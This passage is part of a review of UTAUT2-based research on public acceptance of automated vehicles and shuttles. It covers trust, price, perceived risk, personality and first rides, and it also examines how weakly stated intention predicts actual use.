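The model did much better than guessing the average answer every time, with an average squared error of 0.676 compared with 1.148. But a plain linear regression, which predicts answers directly from other answers without using constructs, had an error of 0.649 and predicted all 19 items more accurately than the model.

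The difference is only about 4%, and the result does not show that the constructs are false. A theory can be valuable for what it explains, even if a regression predicts slightly better. But the result does mean that high predictive power cannot justify the particular structure of the UTAUT2 model. It does not favour the general acceptance factor either. If the model predicts slightly worse because combining items into construct scores discards useful information, combining them all into one score would probably discard more.

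Saravanos advises caution about small differences between the coefficients for usefulness, social influence and enjoyment, and suggests two remedies. One is a second-order model, in which a general positive attitude accounts for what the beliefs share and each belief also has a separate part. Researchers could then check whether these separate parts still predict intention.

The other remedy is to write items about what makes a Level 3 car unusual, such as takeover requests, the limits on where the system works and trust in the handover. Respondents can hardly answer a question about retaking control at roadworks from the same vague impression they use to judge whether the car would be fun.

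## What does the model leave out that matters for a vehicle?

Most vehicle studies based on UTAUT2 drop price value and habit, so they test only five of its seven predictors. Even the full model has no construct for trust, the risk of a crash or the loss of control. It also covers only people who might use the vehicle, not the pedestrians and drivers who must share the road with it. Of the many additions researchers have tried, price and trust most deserve a place in the model, and personality explains very little.

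### Price and habit

Researchers usually drop habit and price value for practical reasons. Respondents have no habit to report, and according to Saravanos, the L3Pilot questionnaire had no set of price value items comparable with those for the other constructs. But habit was the strongest predictor of intention in the 2012 phone study, and it also affected use directly. Without price value, the model cannot show whether people would still want the vehicle if it cost more.

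The survey never mentions a price, so it cannot show that price is unimportant, although Saravanos takes the 83% of variance explained as evidence that the reduced model captures most of what matters. One respondent may have imagined a Level 3 car costing slightly more than an ordinary one, and another a luxury car. Their guesses affect their answers about buying, and the model cannot separate out this effect.

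Robotaxis are easier to study because they charge fares and people can ride them repeatedly. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Using the Extended Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology*, surveyed 2,048 people in China and tested all seven predictors. Price value, usefulness, enjoyment and habit affected intention, and habit also affected use. Ease of use and social influence affected use but not intention, whereas in UTAUT2 they affect use only through intention.

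The result for price value may not last. Wei and colleagues note that operators offer discounts during trials, and that riders may not choose robotaxis once the discounts end or the excitement fades.

Delivery robots have no established price, but researchers can ask how much customers care about prices in general, which is called price sensitivity. *User acceptance of autonomous delivery vehicles*, a survey of 501 people in Germany, included this measure in an extended UTAUT2. Price sensitivity was the second-strongest predictor of intention to use, after trust and ahead of usefulness. The measure describes the customer rather than the offer, so it can show that price matters but not what to charge.

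Cost also mattered in a survey of 811 Europeans about highly automated cars. *Are Consumers Ready to Adopt Highly Automated Passenger Vehicles?*, by Panagiotopoulos, Dimitrakopoulos and colleagues, reports a coefficient of 0.187 for perceived financial cost. The coefficient for enjoyment was slightly larger (0.215), and those for usefulness (0.121), social influence (0.107) and trust (0.107) were smaller.

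The positive cost coefficient is odd, however. The study defines the construct as the costs people expect from buying and using the car, so the coefficient would mean that people who expect higher costs are keener on the car. More likely, people agreed with the items when they found the cost acceptable. The sample was also unusually well educated, with 54% of respondents holding a master's degree or doctorate.

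### How much does trust add?

Researchers add trust to the model more often than any other construct. Most vehicle surveys measure initial trust, which is trust in a system the person has not yet used.

Nordhoff and Lehtonen (2025), in *Examining the effect of personality on user acceptance of conditionally automated vehicles*, added trust, driver engagement and personality to four UTAUT2 constructs. They used the same sample as Nordhoff, Calvert and colleagues, 9,339 drivers in nine countries. Social influence had the largest path coefficient to intention (0.46), followed by trust (0.39), usefulness (0.34), enjoyment (0.31), driver engagement (−0.17) and facilitating conditions (0.08). The model explained 72% of the variance in intention.

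These coefficients are too large to be the separate contributions of the beliefs. Nordhoff and Lehtonen report high correlations between the beliefs, such as 0.73 between usefulness and enjoyment. With those correlations, separate contributions this large would together explain about 180% of the variance in intention, which is impossible. The model apparently treated the beliefs as unrelated except through personality, so each coefficient includes some of what that belief shares with the others.

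The published correlations make it possible to calculate an ordinary regression instead. It gives trust a coefficient of about 0.22, close to the 0.245 that Nordhoff, Calvert and colleagues found. It also shows how much each addition improves on the plain model:

| Predictors in the regression | Variance explained in intention |
|---|---|
| Trust alone | 32% |
| Usefulness, social influence, enjoyment and facilitating conditions | 62.5% |
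| The same four and trust | 66% |
| The same four, trust and driver engagement | 67% |

*Calculated from the published correlations*

Trust explains about a third of the variance on its own but adds only three or four percentage points to what the other beliefs explain. People who trust the car also tend to find it useful and enjoyable, so the model without trust already captures most of what trust could explain.

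The wording of the trust items could bias this gain in either direction. One item measured how hesitant respondents would feel about using the car, which is nearly the opposite of planning to use one, so it may exaggerate the link between trust and intention. But both trust items were worded negatively and reverse-scored, so someone who ticks "agree" throughout would score high on intention and low on trust, which would weaken the link.

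The link between trust and intention also varies by country, with a path coefficient of 0.69 in Hungary but only 0.23 in the United States and 0.21 in China.

### Perceived risk

Perceived risk includes worries about hackers and legal liability as well as crashes. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked about these worries in *Shaping the Future of Urban Mobility*, a survey with 856 valid responses from residents of Shanghai, where highly automated cars were already running on trial. Usefulness was the strongest predictor of willingness to use the cars, and perceived risk reduced that willingness.

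Yu and colleagues also found that people who expected the cars to be easier to use saw them as riskier. They had predicted this because a car without a steering wheel demands less of its passengers but also gives them less control. This could help explain why ease of use has so little overall effect in vehicle studies, since greater perceived risk would offset some of its benefit.

A concern that almost everyone shares can still be a weak predictor, as ease of use was in Berlin. In the survey by Panagiotopoulos and colleagues, 79% of respondents rated road safety as extremely important in a highly automated car, 53% gave legal liability that rating, and 52% gave it to security and data privacy. Only 7% rated social influence that highly, yet trust and social influence had the same coefficient.

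### Is trust separate from usefulness?

Researchers have added trust to the model in several ways. Many make it another predictor of intention. *The central role of trust and perceived risk* (Kenesei, Kökény and colleagues, 2025) puts it between the UTAUT beliefs and intention. In this model, people who find an automated vehicle useful, easy to use and well supported come to trust it more. Trust lowers the risk they perceive, and lower perceived risk raises their intention to use the vehicle. The results suggest that good opinions of the technology are not enough unless they also build trust. In the German delivery study, too, people's expectations of how well the robots would travel on the street and drop off parcels affected their trust.

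Trust could also affect how useful people think a vehicle is. A commuter who doubts that a shuttle will stop for a cyclist has little reason to see it as a useful way to get to work. Only an experiment could settle the direction of causation, for example by testing whether evidence of a good safety record also makes the vehicle seem more useful.

Trust may also be part of usefulness. One usefulness item in the L3Pilot questionnaires asks whether the car would help people reach their destination more safely, and someone who distrusts the car is unlikely to agree. But the two seem at least partly distinct. In the nine-country survey, trust and usefulness correlate at 0.49, or about 0.60 after correction for measurement error, compared with a corrected correlation of 0.93 between usefulness and enjoyment in the European data. Some of the difference may come from the negative wording of the trust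 items. The trust items also load on the general acceptance factor.

Trust should therefore be its own construct, and the item on safety would fit better there than under usefulness. People can find a vehicle useful and still be afraid of it, and an operator would need to respond differently to fear than to doubts about usefulness. *Decoding urban adoption of AI‑driven cabs* (Mustafa, Wang et al., 2026), a UTAUT2 study of driverless taxis in China, recommends public dashboards of the taxis' performance to build trust and a simpler booking interface to make the service easier to use.

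### Giving up control

UTAUT2 covers whether people have the knowledge and resources to use a technology, but not whether they want to keep doing the task themselves. This omission matters little for mobile internet, but it matters for automated vehicles because some people enjoy driving or feel safer in control. In *User acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, Chen, Slade and colleagues (2025) combined a meta-analysis of 107 studies with 20 interviews and identified loss of autonomy and loss of personal control as important influences that the usual models omit.

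The driver engagement scale that Nordhoff and Lehtonen used measures part of what UTAUT2 leaves out. Like the "teaming" scale, it covers drivers' willingness to monitor the car and respond to its requests. People with higher engagement scores tended to have a weaker intention to use the car (a correlation of −0.36).

If this correlation is real, it is a safety problem as well as a finding about acceptance. Level 3 automation depends on drivers responding to takeover requests, and the people who most want the car would be the least willing to respond. But both items were phrased as refusals, such as not wanting to monitor the car, so people who agree with every statement may have contributed to the correlation.

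### Personality

Nordhoff and Lehtonen also tested the "big five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). All except conscientiousness predicted intention, but every coefficient was below 0.10. Together, the five traits would add less than one percentage point to the variance explained by the regression calculated above.

Personality could still matter indirectly by shaping people's beliefs, but it explained only 7% to 10% of the variance in each belief. The clearest links were that extraverts reported more social influence (0.20) and that people who get nervous easily trusted the car less (−0.20). Nordhoff and Lehtonen conclude that designing cars around their customers' personalities may not increase trust or acceptance much.

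The model measured each trait with a single item, which could have weakened these links. Conscientiousness, for example, was judged only by whether respondents saw themselves as someone who does a thorough job. Personality explained 37% of the variance in trust in China but only 2% in Germany. That gap seems too large to come from personality alone, and national differences in how people answer questionnaires may account for some of it.

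### What the meta-analyses find

In the meta-analysis *What drives people to use automated vehicles?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2021) combined data from 36 studies to fit a Technology Acceptance Model that included trust and perceived risk. Trust contributed most to acceptance, followed by usefulness and perceived risk, and ease of use contributed least. Trust also contributed most in every subgroup by region, level of automation and age. Perceived risk mattered only in the American, fully automated and middle-aged subgroups.

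Trust may have come first partly because the model had no constructs for enjoyment or social influence, so effects that trust shares with them could be attributed to trust alone. Gopinath and Narayanamurthy (2022), in *Early bird catches the worm!*, covered more predictors in 65 studies with 37,076 respondents. They identified usefulness, attitude, trust, safety, enjoyment and social influence as critical, and found that the level of automation, the type of ownership and culture changed the strength of several links.

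Ease of use has a weak effect in the meta-analyses by Zhang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, but *Users' acceptance of private automated vehicles*, a systematic review, found a positive pooled correlation between ease of use and attitudes and intentions. The results are compatible, as they were in Trikala, because a pooled correlation does not hold the other beliefs constant. The review also found that people who knew more about automated vehicles had a weaker intention to use them, which suggests that information campaigns may not raise demand.

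Most of the studies in the systematic review relied on people's own reports of their beliefs and intentions. If a general attitude or a habit of agreeing raises the correlations in each study, pooling the studies will reduce chance error but not this bias.

### People outside the vehicle

In UTAUT2, everyone is a possible user. A cyclist who meets a Level 3 car at a junction has not chosen to use it, so intention to use is the wrong outcome to measure for them. Schrauth, Funk and colleagues (2021), in *The acceptance of conditionally automated cars*, argue that introducing these cars should not leave other road users worse off or expose them to new risks.

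Schrauth and colleagues analysed 5,827 responses to a survey conducted in seven countries between December 2019 and February 2020, comparing pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists with drivers of ordinary cars. Acceptance was fairly positive overall, but drivers were more accepting than the other three groups. Trust in the technology also played a significant role in acceptance. The researchers suggest that external displays or signals could reduce uncertainty among people near an automated car by letting it communicate with them.

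People can tolerate automated cars on the road without wanting one. In the same project's survey, 39% of respondents agreed that they would probably not use a Level 3 car when available, and 33% disagreed. A positively phrased item might have drawn more favourable answers, but a study of intention alone would still have missed respondents' fairly positive view of the cars as road users.

People may also feel differently about the same vehicle depending on how they encounter it. Schrauth and colleagues cite an Arizona study whose respondents felt safer driving near an automated vehicle than walking or cycling near one. They also cite behavioural research suggesting that other road users might exploit cautious automated cars, for example by taking the right of way because they know the car will stop. This could make the cars slower and less useful to their passengers, and a survey of users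 alone would miss that effect.

An automated car's effects on other people can also influence whether someone wants to use it. Yu and colleagues found that people in Shanghai were more willing to use automated cars if they saw wider benefits, such as those for traffic and the environment.

### How people travel now

People deciding whether to use an automated vehicle compare it with how they travel now. UTAUT2's habit construct covers only habitual use of the new technology, but for someone who has driven to work for twenty years, the relevant habit is driving. That habit may be why frequent drivers in Trikala were less inclined to use the shuttle.

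*Behavioral acceptance of automated vehicles* (Nazari, Noruzoliaee and Mohammadian, 2023) uses a California survey to jointly model willingness to accept automated vehicles, concern about their safety and how many miles a person currently drives each year. Modelling acceptance separately could be misleading if something unmeasured affects more than one of these. For example, a nervous driver may drive little and also worry about automated cars, which would make low mileage look like a cause of the worry. Nazari and colleagues advise policymakers who want to popularise the vehicles to focus on people who worry about cost or safety and people who drive little.

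Public transport users also differ from one another. *Will Conventional Public Transport Users Adopt Autonomous Public Transport?* (2025) combines UTAUT with people's satisfaction with their current public transport and their loyalty to it. For bus rapid transit users, the important predictors were usefulness, ease of use, trust and loyalty to conventional public transport.

Dissatisfaction with human driving may matter too. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) points out that acceptance studies measure views of the new technology's qualities rather than dissatisfaction with the existing system. Someone who thinks human drivers in their area are becoming more dangerous may support automated driving without finding it especially enjoyable or easy to use.

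### A short model or a longer one?

The main argument for the short model is that its results are easier to compare across studies. Two studies with the same five constructs can show whether enjoyment matters more for shuttles than for cars, although differences in questionnaire items make that hard. Each extension makes comparison harder. The German delivery study measured price sensitivity, the European car survey measured perceived financial cost, and the Chinese robotaxi study measured price value, so their results can't be pooled as if they were for the same construct.

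Saravanos suggests combining UTAUT2 with environmental values, economic benefits, support from authorities, cost barriers, cybersecurity, privacy and the reasons for and against connected vehicles. The combined model would have more than twice as many constructs as the current vehicle version, even though respondents in this field barely distinguish usefulness from enjoyment. A longer questionnaire would probably also produce more careless answers.

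Critics can also object that each extension may fit its own sample better than it would fit others. The main danger is that researchers choose items and constructs after seeing the answers. Nordhoff and Lehtonen, for example, removed items with low loadings until enjoyment and facilitating conditions had only one item each. Adding a predictor also raises the variance explained in the sample by chance, but only slightly. In a sample of 300 people whose beliefs already explain 60% of the variance in intention, a useless predictor would add only about 0.1 percentage points on average.

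Trust belongs in the model because its effect recurs across many studies and regions, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one sample, even if it adds only a few percentage points to the variance explained. Price also belongs because it influences people's choices once a vehicle is on sale, though it may add little in a survey that mentions no price. The effect of perceived risk seems to depend on the vehicle and the respondents, and the evidence does not justify adding personality.

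The nine-country survey could provide a stricter test. Researchers could fit the model with and without trust in eight countries, predict intention in the ninth, and repeat this for each country. If the model with trust predicted better in the held-out countries, that would answer the criticism that adding trust only improves the fit to the sample. The improvement may be small in some countries, because the effect of trust varies so much between them.

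## Do people's answers change after a ride?

After a first ride in an automated vehicle, people tend to trust it more and find it easier to use than they expected. Their intention to use one changes much less.

A ride can change people's average ratings without changing how their beliefs relate to their intention to use the vehicle. If a ride made everyone rate a shuttle one point higher on both usefulness and intention, the averages would rise but the correlation between the two would stay the same. Averages are useful for forecasting demand, but judging whether a model fitted to imagined vehicles also holds for real ones requires looking at the links between beliefs and intention.

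### Imagined vehicles and willing riders

Most car surveys, including L3Pilot's, ask people about a vehicle they have never used, so respondents have to guess how easy it would be to use. Some questions may be too hard to answer by guessing. *Acceptance of Automated Shuttles* (2022), a German study, surveyed 35 people after they had read a description of an automated shuttle, and again after each of two rides. Before the first ride, the answers on facilitating conditions and perceived risk were so inconsistent that the study left both scales out of that round's analysis. All the scales became more reliable with each round.

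People who have ridden automated shuttles are not a cross-section of the public. Fonzone, Fountas and colleagues, in *How Autonomous Bus Trials Affect Passengers' Views*, surveyed 490 passengers in the first two months of Scotland's full-size automated bus service. Of these, 83% were there to try out the technology and only 6% were commuting. According to *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), which draws on 18 interviews with users in China, people first rode a robotaxi because it was cheap, because an acquaintance recommended it or because it was new.

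Studies that recruit volunteers have the same problem. Of the 35 German participants, 80% were already strongly interested in automated cars.

Self-selection raises average ratings and can weaken the correlations between constructs. If only keen people ride, their ratings vary less, so there is less variation for a model to explain. A correlation of 0.70 between a belief and intention in the whole population would fall to about 0.51 among riders whose belief scores varied only 60% as much. This may be one reason regression explained less of the variance in intention in Trikala (59%) than in the European L3Pilot data (about 66%).

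### Do average ratings move?

The largest comparison comes from Mainz, Germany, where a free automated minibus ran along 600 metres of riverside road in August 2018. *User acceptance of automated public transport* (Bernhard, Oberfeld and colleagues, 2020) compared 578 people who had not yet ridden it with 364 different people who had. The two groups were similar in age and gender. On a seven-point scale, riders found the minibus easier to understand (5.95 versus 5.27) and were more likely to think automated driving safer than conventional public transport (4.61 versus 4.29). Intention to use automated public transport was almost the same in both groups (5.93 for riders versus 5.81).

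Different people answered, so some of these gaps may reflect who chose to ride. If keener people were more likely to ride, the ride's effect on intention was even smaller than 0.12.

Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues (2023), in *Acceptance and Trust*, avoided this problem by asking the same people twice. They recruited 30 drivers who had never used a Level 3 car and showed them a short video about Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot system. The drivers then filled in a questionnaire, tried the system on a German motorway and filled in the questionnaire again. Drive Pilot worked only at speeds up to 60 km/h and when following another vehicle. On average, each driver activated it about five times, for around three minutes at a time.

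Ease of use rose from 5.57 to 6.29 out of 7, facilitating conditions from 5.28 to 6.02 and trust from 4.84 to 6.12. The rise in intention, from 5.60 to 6.03, was only just statistically significant. Social influence hardly changed (4.74 before, 4.62 after), which is unsurprising because people don't learn what their friends think from a drive. Usefulness seems to have risen most, from 4.00 to 6.29, but its published mean and standard deviation after the drive are identical to those for ease of use, so one pair may be a misprint.

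Ratings for ease of use were higher, but some drivers still could not use the system as intended. Nine of the 30 felt unable to turn their attention away from the road, and four found the automated drive as tiring as driving themselves. Some drivers also let go of the wheel when the car was only in Level 2 mode, and the car had to warn them to hold it again.

*What drives people to accept automated vehicles?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger field experiment in which 300 students rode as passengers in a Level 3 car. The survey questions were all about fully self-driving (Level 5) cars. After the ride, the students rated such cars as more trustworthy, more useful and easier to use, but their intention to use one did not rise.

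The 35 German participants thought they were riding in an automated vehicle, but a human was driving it from behind a partition. The researchers described this person as a safety driver. Participants' intention to use automated vehicles rose slightly after the first ride, but not significantly. With a sample of 35, the study could reliably detect only a change about twice as large or larger.

| Study | Respondents | Usefulness | Ease of use | Trust | Intention |
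|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernhard and colleagues, minibus | 578 before, 364 others after | +0.17 | +0.68 | Not compared | +0.12 (n.s.) |
| Schwindt-Drews and colleagues, Level 3 car | Same 30 | +2.29 (possible misprint) | +0.72 | +1.28 | +0.43 |
| Xu and colleagues, Level 3 car | Same 300 | Rose | Rose | Rose | No rise |
| *Acceptance of Automated Shuttles*, simulated shuttle | Same 35 | Not compared | Not asked | Not asked | Slight rise (n.s.) |

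*Changes in points on a seven-point scale; n.s. = not statistically significant. The usefulness figure for the minibus is the average of three items, and the significance of its change in intention is calculated from published results.*

### Why intention lags behind the beliefs

Most participants were keen before they got in, so their intention had little room to rise. But the Mainz results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. In that survey, the coefficients for predicting intention were 0.52 for usefulness and 0.28 for ease of use. If these were causal effects, the riders' higher ratings should have raised their intention by about 0.3 points, not 0.12. The same shortfall appears in the regression as a small negative coefficient for having ridden (−0.09), meaning that riders had a slightly weaker intention than non-riders with the same beliefs.

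Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern within the same people, whose beliefs improved after a ride while their intention to use the vehicle did not. People who find a vehicle more useful than others do are also keener to use it, but persuading someone that it is useful may not make them equally keen. Operators should therefore be cautious about using UTAUT2 coefficients to predict how much improving a belief would raise intention.

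### Riders who expected more

Average ratings can also hide disappointment. *What impressions do users have after a ride in an automated shuttle?* (Nordhoff, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is based on interviews with 30 people after a ride on Olli, a shuttle that covered 700 metres of a Berlin campus at about 8 km/h. Each person rode for 8 to 12 minutes with a steward but no other passengers. The same interviews later appeared in Nordhoff's thesis.

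Seventeen of the 30 riders had expected something close to a fully automated vehicle that could handle any traffic situation without human help. Instead, the shuttle followed a pre-programmed route and needed the steward to steer it around obstacles. Fifteen mentioned its abrupt braking, and 12 its inability to overtake. Before the ride, one rider would have agreed to try the shuttle on public roads without a steward, but no longer would after it braked sharply. Another said the ride had corrected an overly optimistic view of the technology without making the technology less appealing.

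Some riders also lost interest once they thought about their own journeys. One liked automated shuttles in general but could not think of a daily trip in Berlin for which a shuttle would be better than the bicycle or the underground. A questionnaire item on whether shuttles are useful would probably have missed this. In an earlier survey, 384 people who had ridden the same shuttle gave more positive answers than the interviewees. Nordhoff and colleagues suggest that questionnaires encourage people to agree without much reflection, whereas an interview of about 50 minutes gives them time to think.

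The interviewees were also probably more interested in the technology than most people, which may have made their expectations unusually high. Twenty-three had taken part in earlier experiments on car-sharing or electric vehicles, and 24 were men.

The Scottish bus passengers were more easily satisfied. About 62% said the technology was better than they had expected, and 94.5% said it at least met their expectations. But Fonzone and colleagues asked about these expectations after the ride, when a good journey could have changed how passengers remembered them. The Scottish bus was also much faster than Olli. The effect of a ride probably depends on how well the vehicle performs compared with what people expected, so results from one trial may not apply to another vehicle.

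### Robotaxi riders and everyone else

Robotaxi surveys often compare people who have ridden with people who haven't. *Self-Driving Taxis Gain Trust Among Users* (Hope, 2024) reports a study by the market research company J.D. Power in which American consumers were sceptical of robotaxis until they tried one, then became more positive. Some of the difference between riders and non-riders may have existed before the ride, because people who already trust the technology have more reason to get in.

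Trust does not fully determine who rides, though. In The Harris Poll UK's *We'll Try Driverless Taxis Before We Trust Them*, 40% of UK adults said they would consider using a driverless taxi in a city, while 49% thought such taxis would be less safe than ones with a human driver. The pollsters classed 31% of adults as willing to try one before they felt fully comfortable. If such people make up a large share of first-time riders, self-selection explains less of the gap in trust between riders and non-riders.

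Following the same people avoids the problem. *Users' Trust Evolvement in Fully Driverless Robotaxis During First Ride* (2026) does this for trust, but only during one ride.

### Do the links between beliefs and intention move?

The Mainz survey provides the most precise test. Bernhard and colleagues checked whether usefulness and ease of use predicted intention more strongly among riders than among non-riders. The differences were 0.01 and 0.02, each with a margin of error of about 0.06, so the links were practically the same in both groups. But the survey covered only two of the seven UTAUT2 predictors, and it measured ease of use and intention with one item each.

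Other studies found stronger links between people's beliefs and their acceptance after a ride. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, usefulness predicted intention better after the students had ridden in the car, and ease of use predicted it only then. *Road tests of self-driving vehicles* (2019), another field study with a Level 3 car, reports that direct experience made its model better at explaining whether people accept tests of self-driving cars on public roads.

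Explained variance increased most among the 35 German riders. For them, the model explained 28% of the variance in intention before the first ride, 54% after it and 61% after the second (adjusted R²). Usefulness was the only significant predictor each time. Perceived risk added almost nothing to the explained variance after either ride, even though the second included an unexplained stop and a detour for half the group. The researchers conclude that UTAUT2 works better for people who have used the vehicle.

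That conclusion is premature. With 35 people, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 20 points. The participants also answered the same questions three times within two hours, so they could remember their earlier answers and respond more consistently, which would raise both the reliability of the scales and the variance explained. Xu and colleagues also questioned the same people twice. In Mainz, everyone answered only once, and the links did not change. Repetition may therefore account for some of the increase, although a ride could also give people a clearer basis for their answers.

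The links stayed the same or grew stronger after a ride. If imagining a vehicle had inflated them, they should have weakened. Respondents' lack of experience is therefore unlikely to explain why the L3Pilot analyses accounted for so much of the variance in intention.

Usefulness predicted intention both before and after the ride in all three studies that tested it. The evidence on ease of use is mixed, and the evidence on enjoyment is very limited because only the study of 35 people measured it both before and after a ride. It is therefore still unclear whether enjoyment or usefulness matters more for real cars, a point on which the L3Pilot analyses differ. Fitting the survey's model to data from the people who tried L3Pilot's prototypes on real roads would be a more direct test.

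### Beyond the first ride

These before-and-after studies mostly measured first impressions. In Mainz, people usually answered as they left the minibus, and the 35 German riders gave all their answers within two hours. An improvement measured so soon could fade as the novelty wears off.

Chee, Susilo and Wong (2021), in *Longitudinal interactions between experienced users' service valuations and willingness-to-use*, questioned 185 passengers of a small automated bus in Stockholm shortly after the service began and again four months later. At first, willingness to use the bus depended on how satisfied people were with its safety and travel time. As they gained experience, comfort became the most important factor. People who had given up on the bus may have dropped out of the panel, so the shift may apply only to those who stayed interested.

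In *The dynamic and long-term changes of automated bus service adoption*, Zhao, Susilo and Pernestål (2022) surveyed users of an automated bus service 6, 11 and 14 months after its launch. Good information about the service attracted people at first, but they were less inclined to keep using it if the ride was less comfortable, the buses less frequent or the journey slower than they had expected.

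Both studies show that people's reasons for using a service can change over months, which a survey after a single ride would miss. But the studies measured qualities of the service rather than UTAUT2 constructs, so they don't show which of the model's coefficients would change.

A few minutes with a Level 3 car may also not show what owning one is like. Several of the drivers who could not look away from the road in Drive Pilot expected to be able to after more practice, and Schwindt-Drews and colleagues recommend studying longer or repeated trips. If those drivers are right, the car would become more useful to them with practice, because they could then use the time it frees.

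## Does stated intention predict use?

People who say they intend to use a technology use it more, on average, than people who say they don't intend to. Across technologies, the correlation between intention and use is about 0.5, but it varies widely between studies and is weaker when researchers measure use from records rather than self-reports. For automated vehicles the link is almost untested, because most studies measure only intention.

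### Explaining differences and forecasting numbers

Researchers report R² in vehicle studies because they want to know why some respondents are keener than others, whereas a city ordering shuttles needs to know how many residents will ride. An invented survey of five people shows that a model can explain differences in keenness well and still predict ridership badly.

| Person | Finds the shuttle useful (1–5) | Intends to use it (1–5) | Rode in the following month |
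|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | No |
| B | 3 | 3 | No |
| C | 3 | 4 | No |
| D | 4 | 4 | No |
| E | 5 | 5 | Yes |

Usefulness explains 79% of the variance in intention here, more than all five beliefs did in the Trikala regression. Average intention is 3.8, and three of the five people agree that they will use the shuttle, but only one uses it.

If everyone had answered one point lower on intention, only person E would have agreed, which matches the actual take-up, but R² would still be 79%.

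Even if intention correlates strongly with use, a survey of intention cannot by itself forecast how many people will ride. In the table the correlation is 0.80, because the keenest person is the one who rode, but counting everyone who agreed would still predict three times too many riders. Forecasters need a conversion rate, such as the share of people answering 5 who go on to ride. They can only estimate one where a service is already running, and it may not apply to a service with a different fare or route. The average intention of 3.74 in Trikala is therefore very weak evidence of how many people would pay for a permanent shuttle.

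### How strong is the link?

*A Meta-Analytic Evaluation of UTAUT2* pooled 60 studies with more than 122,000 observations and found that the path from intention to actual use was the strongest in the model, which leaves open how strong it is in absolute terms. Many UTAUT2 studies can't test this path because they don't include use as an outcome. Of the 66 empirical studies based on the model that Tamilmani, Rana and Dwivedi (2018) reviewed in *Use of 'Habit' is Not a Habit in Understanding Individual Technology Adoption*, only 22 did.

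A meta-analysis of UTAUT by Blut and colleagues found a correlation of 0.50 between intention and use, after correction for measurement error, across 192 results from 67,497 people. Intention therefore accounts for about 25% of the variance in use. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about two thirds of the people with above-average intention will also have above-average use, compared with half if the two were unrelated.

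The correlation between intention and use varies widely. Blut and colleagues estimate that in 80% of settings the true correlation lies between 0.17 and 0.83, or from very weak to very strong. They could not explain this variation by the samples' age or gender mix, national culture or the year of the study. In *Rethinking the Intention to Behavior Link in Information Technology Use*, Jeyaraj (2021) examined 113 studies. Some found that intention affected use and others did not, and differences in research design did not explain why. Nobody can therefore predict where in that range the correlation for an automated shuttle would fall.

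The beliefs in the model also have weaker links with use than with intention:

| Construct | Correlation with intention | Correlation with use |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Performance expectancy | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Hedonic motivation | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Price value | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Effort expectancy | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Social influence | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Facilitating conditions | 0.39 | 0.37 |

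*Averages from Blut and colleagues, corrected for measurement error*

When Blut and colleagues fitted UTAUT2 to these averages, it explained 63% of the variance in intention but only 36% of the variance in use. The path from intention to use was 0.20, compared with 0.33 in the 2012 phone study. The path from habit was much larger, at 0.37.

Intention adds little to the model's prediction of use. Based on the published correlations, habit and facilitating conditions alone would explain about 34% of the variance in use, and adding intention raises that by about two percentage points. This estimate is rough because each correlation comes from a different group of studies, and only 24 results link habit to use. It also applies to technologies that people already use regularly. Intention probably matters more for a new automated shuttle, as it did among less experienced phone users in 2012.

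In Trikala, the five beliefs explained 59% of the variance in intention. If they affected use only through intention, and intention had the average correlation of 0.50 with use, they would explain about 15% of the variance in use (0.59 × 0.50²). The figure would be 2% with a correlation of 0.17 and about 40% with a correlation of 0.83. These figures would be higher if the beliefs also affected use directly.

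### What happens to behaviour when intention changes

An operator running a campaign wants to know whether strengthening people's intention to ride will lead them to ride more. A correlation between intention and use can't show this, because living next to a stop may increase both. Researchers can test it by raising intention in a randomly chosen group and comparing that group's use with a control group's.

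*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) collected 47 experiments that strengthened people's intentions and then measured their behaviour. On average, the interventions raised intention by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. The typical person in the treated group therefore scored higher than about 75% of the control group on intention, but higher than only about 64% on behaviour.

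In experiments, raising intention by 0.66 standard deviations changed behaviour by 0.36, a result psychologists often cite as a warning. In *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, Sheeran and Webb argue that how well intention predicts behaviour does not show how much behaviour will change if intention is changed. That is right in principle, but here the correlational and experimental evidence agree rather well. McDermott (2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and behaviour. If that whole correlation were causal, the same increase in intention would change behaviour by 0.53 × 0.66 ≈ 0.35, almost exactly what the experiments found. A gap of this size is what one should expect from a link of moderate strength.

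The match may be partly luck, because the correlation and the experiments come from different studies. The interventions may also have changed behaviour by means other than intention, for example by reminding people to act. McDermott contrasts the result with a later meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau, which found a weaker effect for physical activity. Exercise may be the better comparison for a daily journey, since people have to repeat both and fit them around everything else.

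In the vehicle experiments, giving people a ride improved their beliefs more than their intention to use the vehicle, and a change in intention usually produces a smaller change in behaviour. A campaign that makes people rate a shuttle as much more useful could therefore add very few passengers.

### Reported and recorded use

Most of the evidence so far relies on people's own accounts of what they do. *Toward a better understanding of behavioral intention and system usage constructs* (Wu and Du, 2012) compared three measures: actual usage, as recorded in system logs, for example; reported usage, such as the hours a person says they spend; and assessed usage, a person's rating of how much they use the system. Intention correlated most strongly with assessed usage and least with actual usage. Wu and Du concluded that intention is not a good surrogate for usage.

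Self-reported use is a poor guide to recorded use in other fields too. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Parry and colleagues pooled 106 comparisons of self-reported and logged digital media use and found an average correlation of 0.38. People may remember public transport trips more easily than minutes on a phone, especially if they have made only two or three. But a regular passenger who answers "often" is giving an impression, much as a phone user does.

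Intention correlates more strongly with reported use than with objectively measured use, even though inaccurate memory alone would weaken the correlation with reported use. A likely reason is common method bias, which is correlation between answers that arises because they come from the same person, questionnaire and moment. Someone in a good mood, or with a habit of ticking "agree", will score higher on both intention and use. People also like to appear consistent, so a respondent who has just declared a firm intention to use a service may overestimate how often they use it.

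A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the true correlation between intention and use is 0.30, and that a quarter of the variance in each set of answers comes from the respondent's general way of answering. The correlation between the two sets of answers will be:

0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 ≈ 0.48

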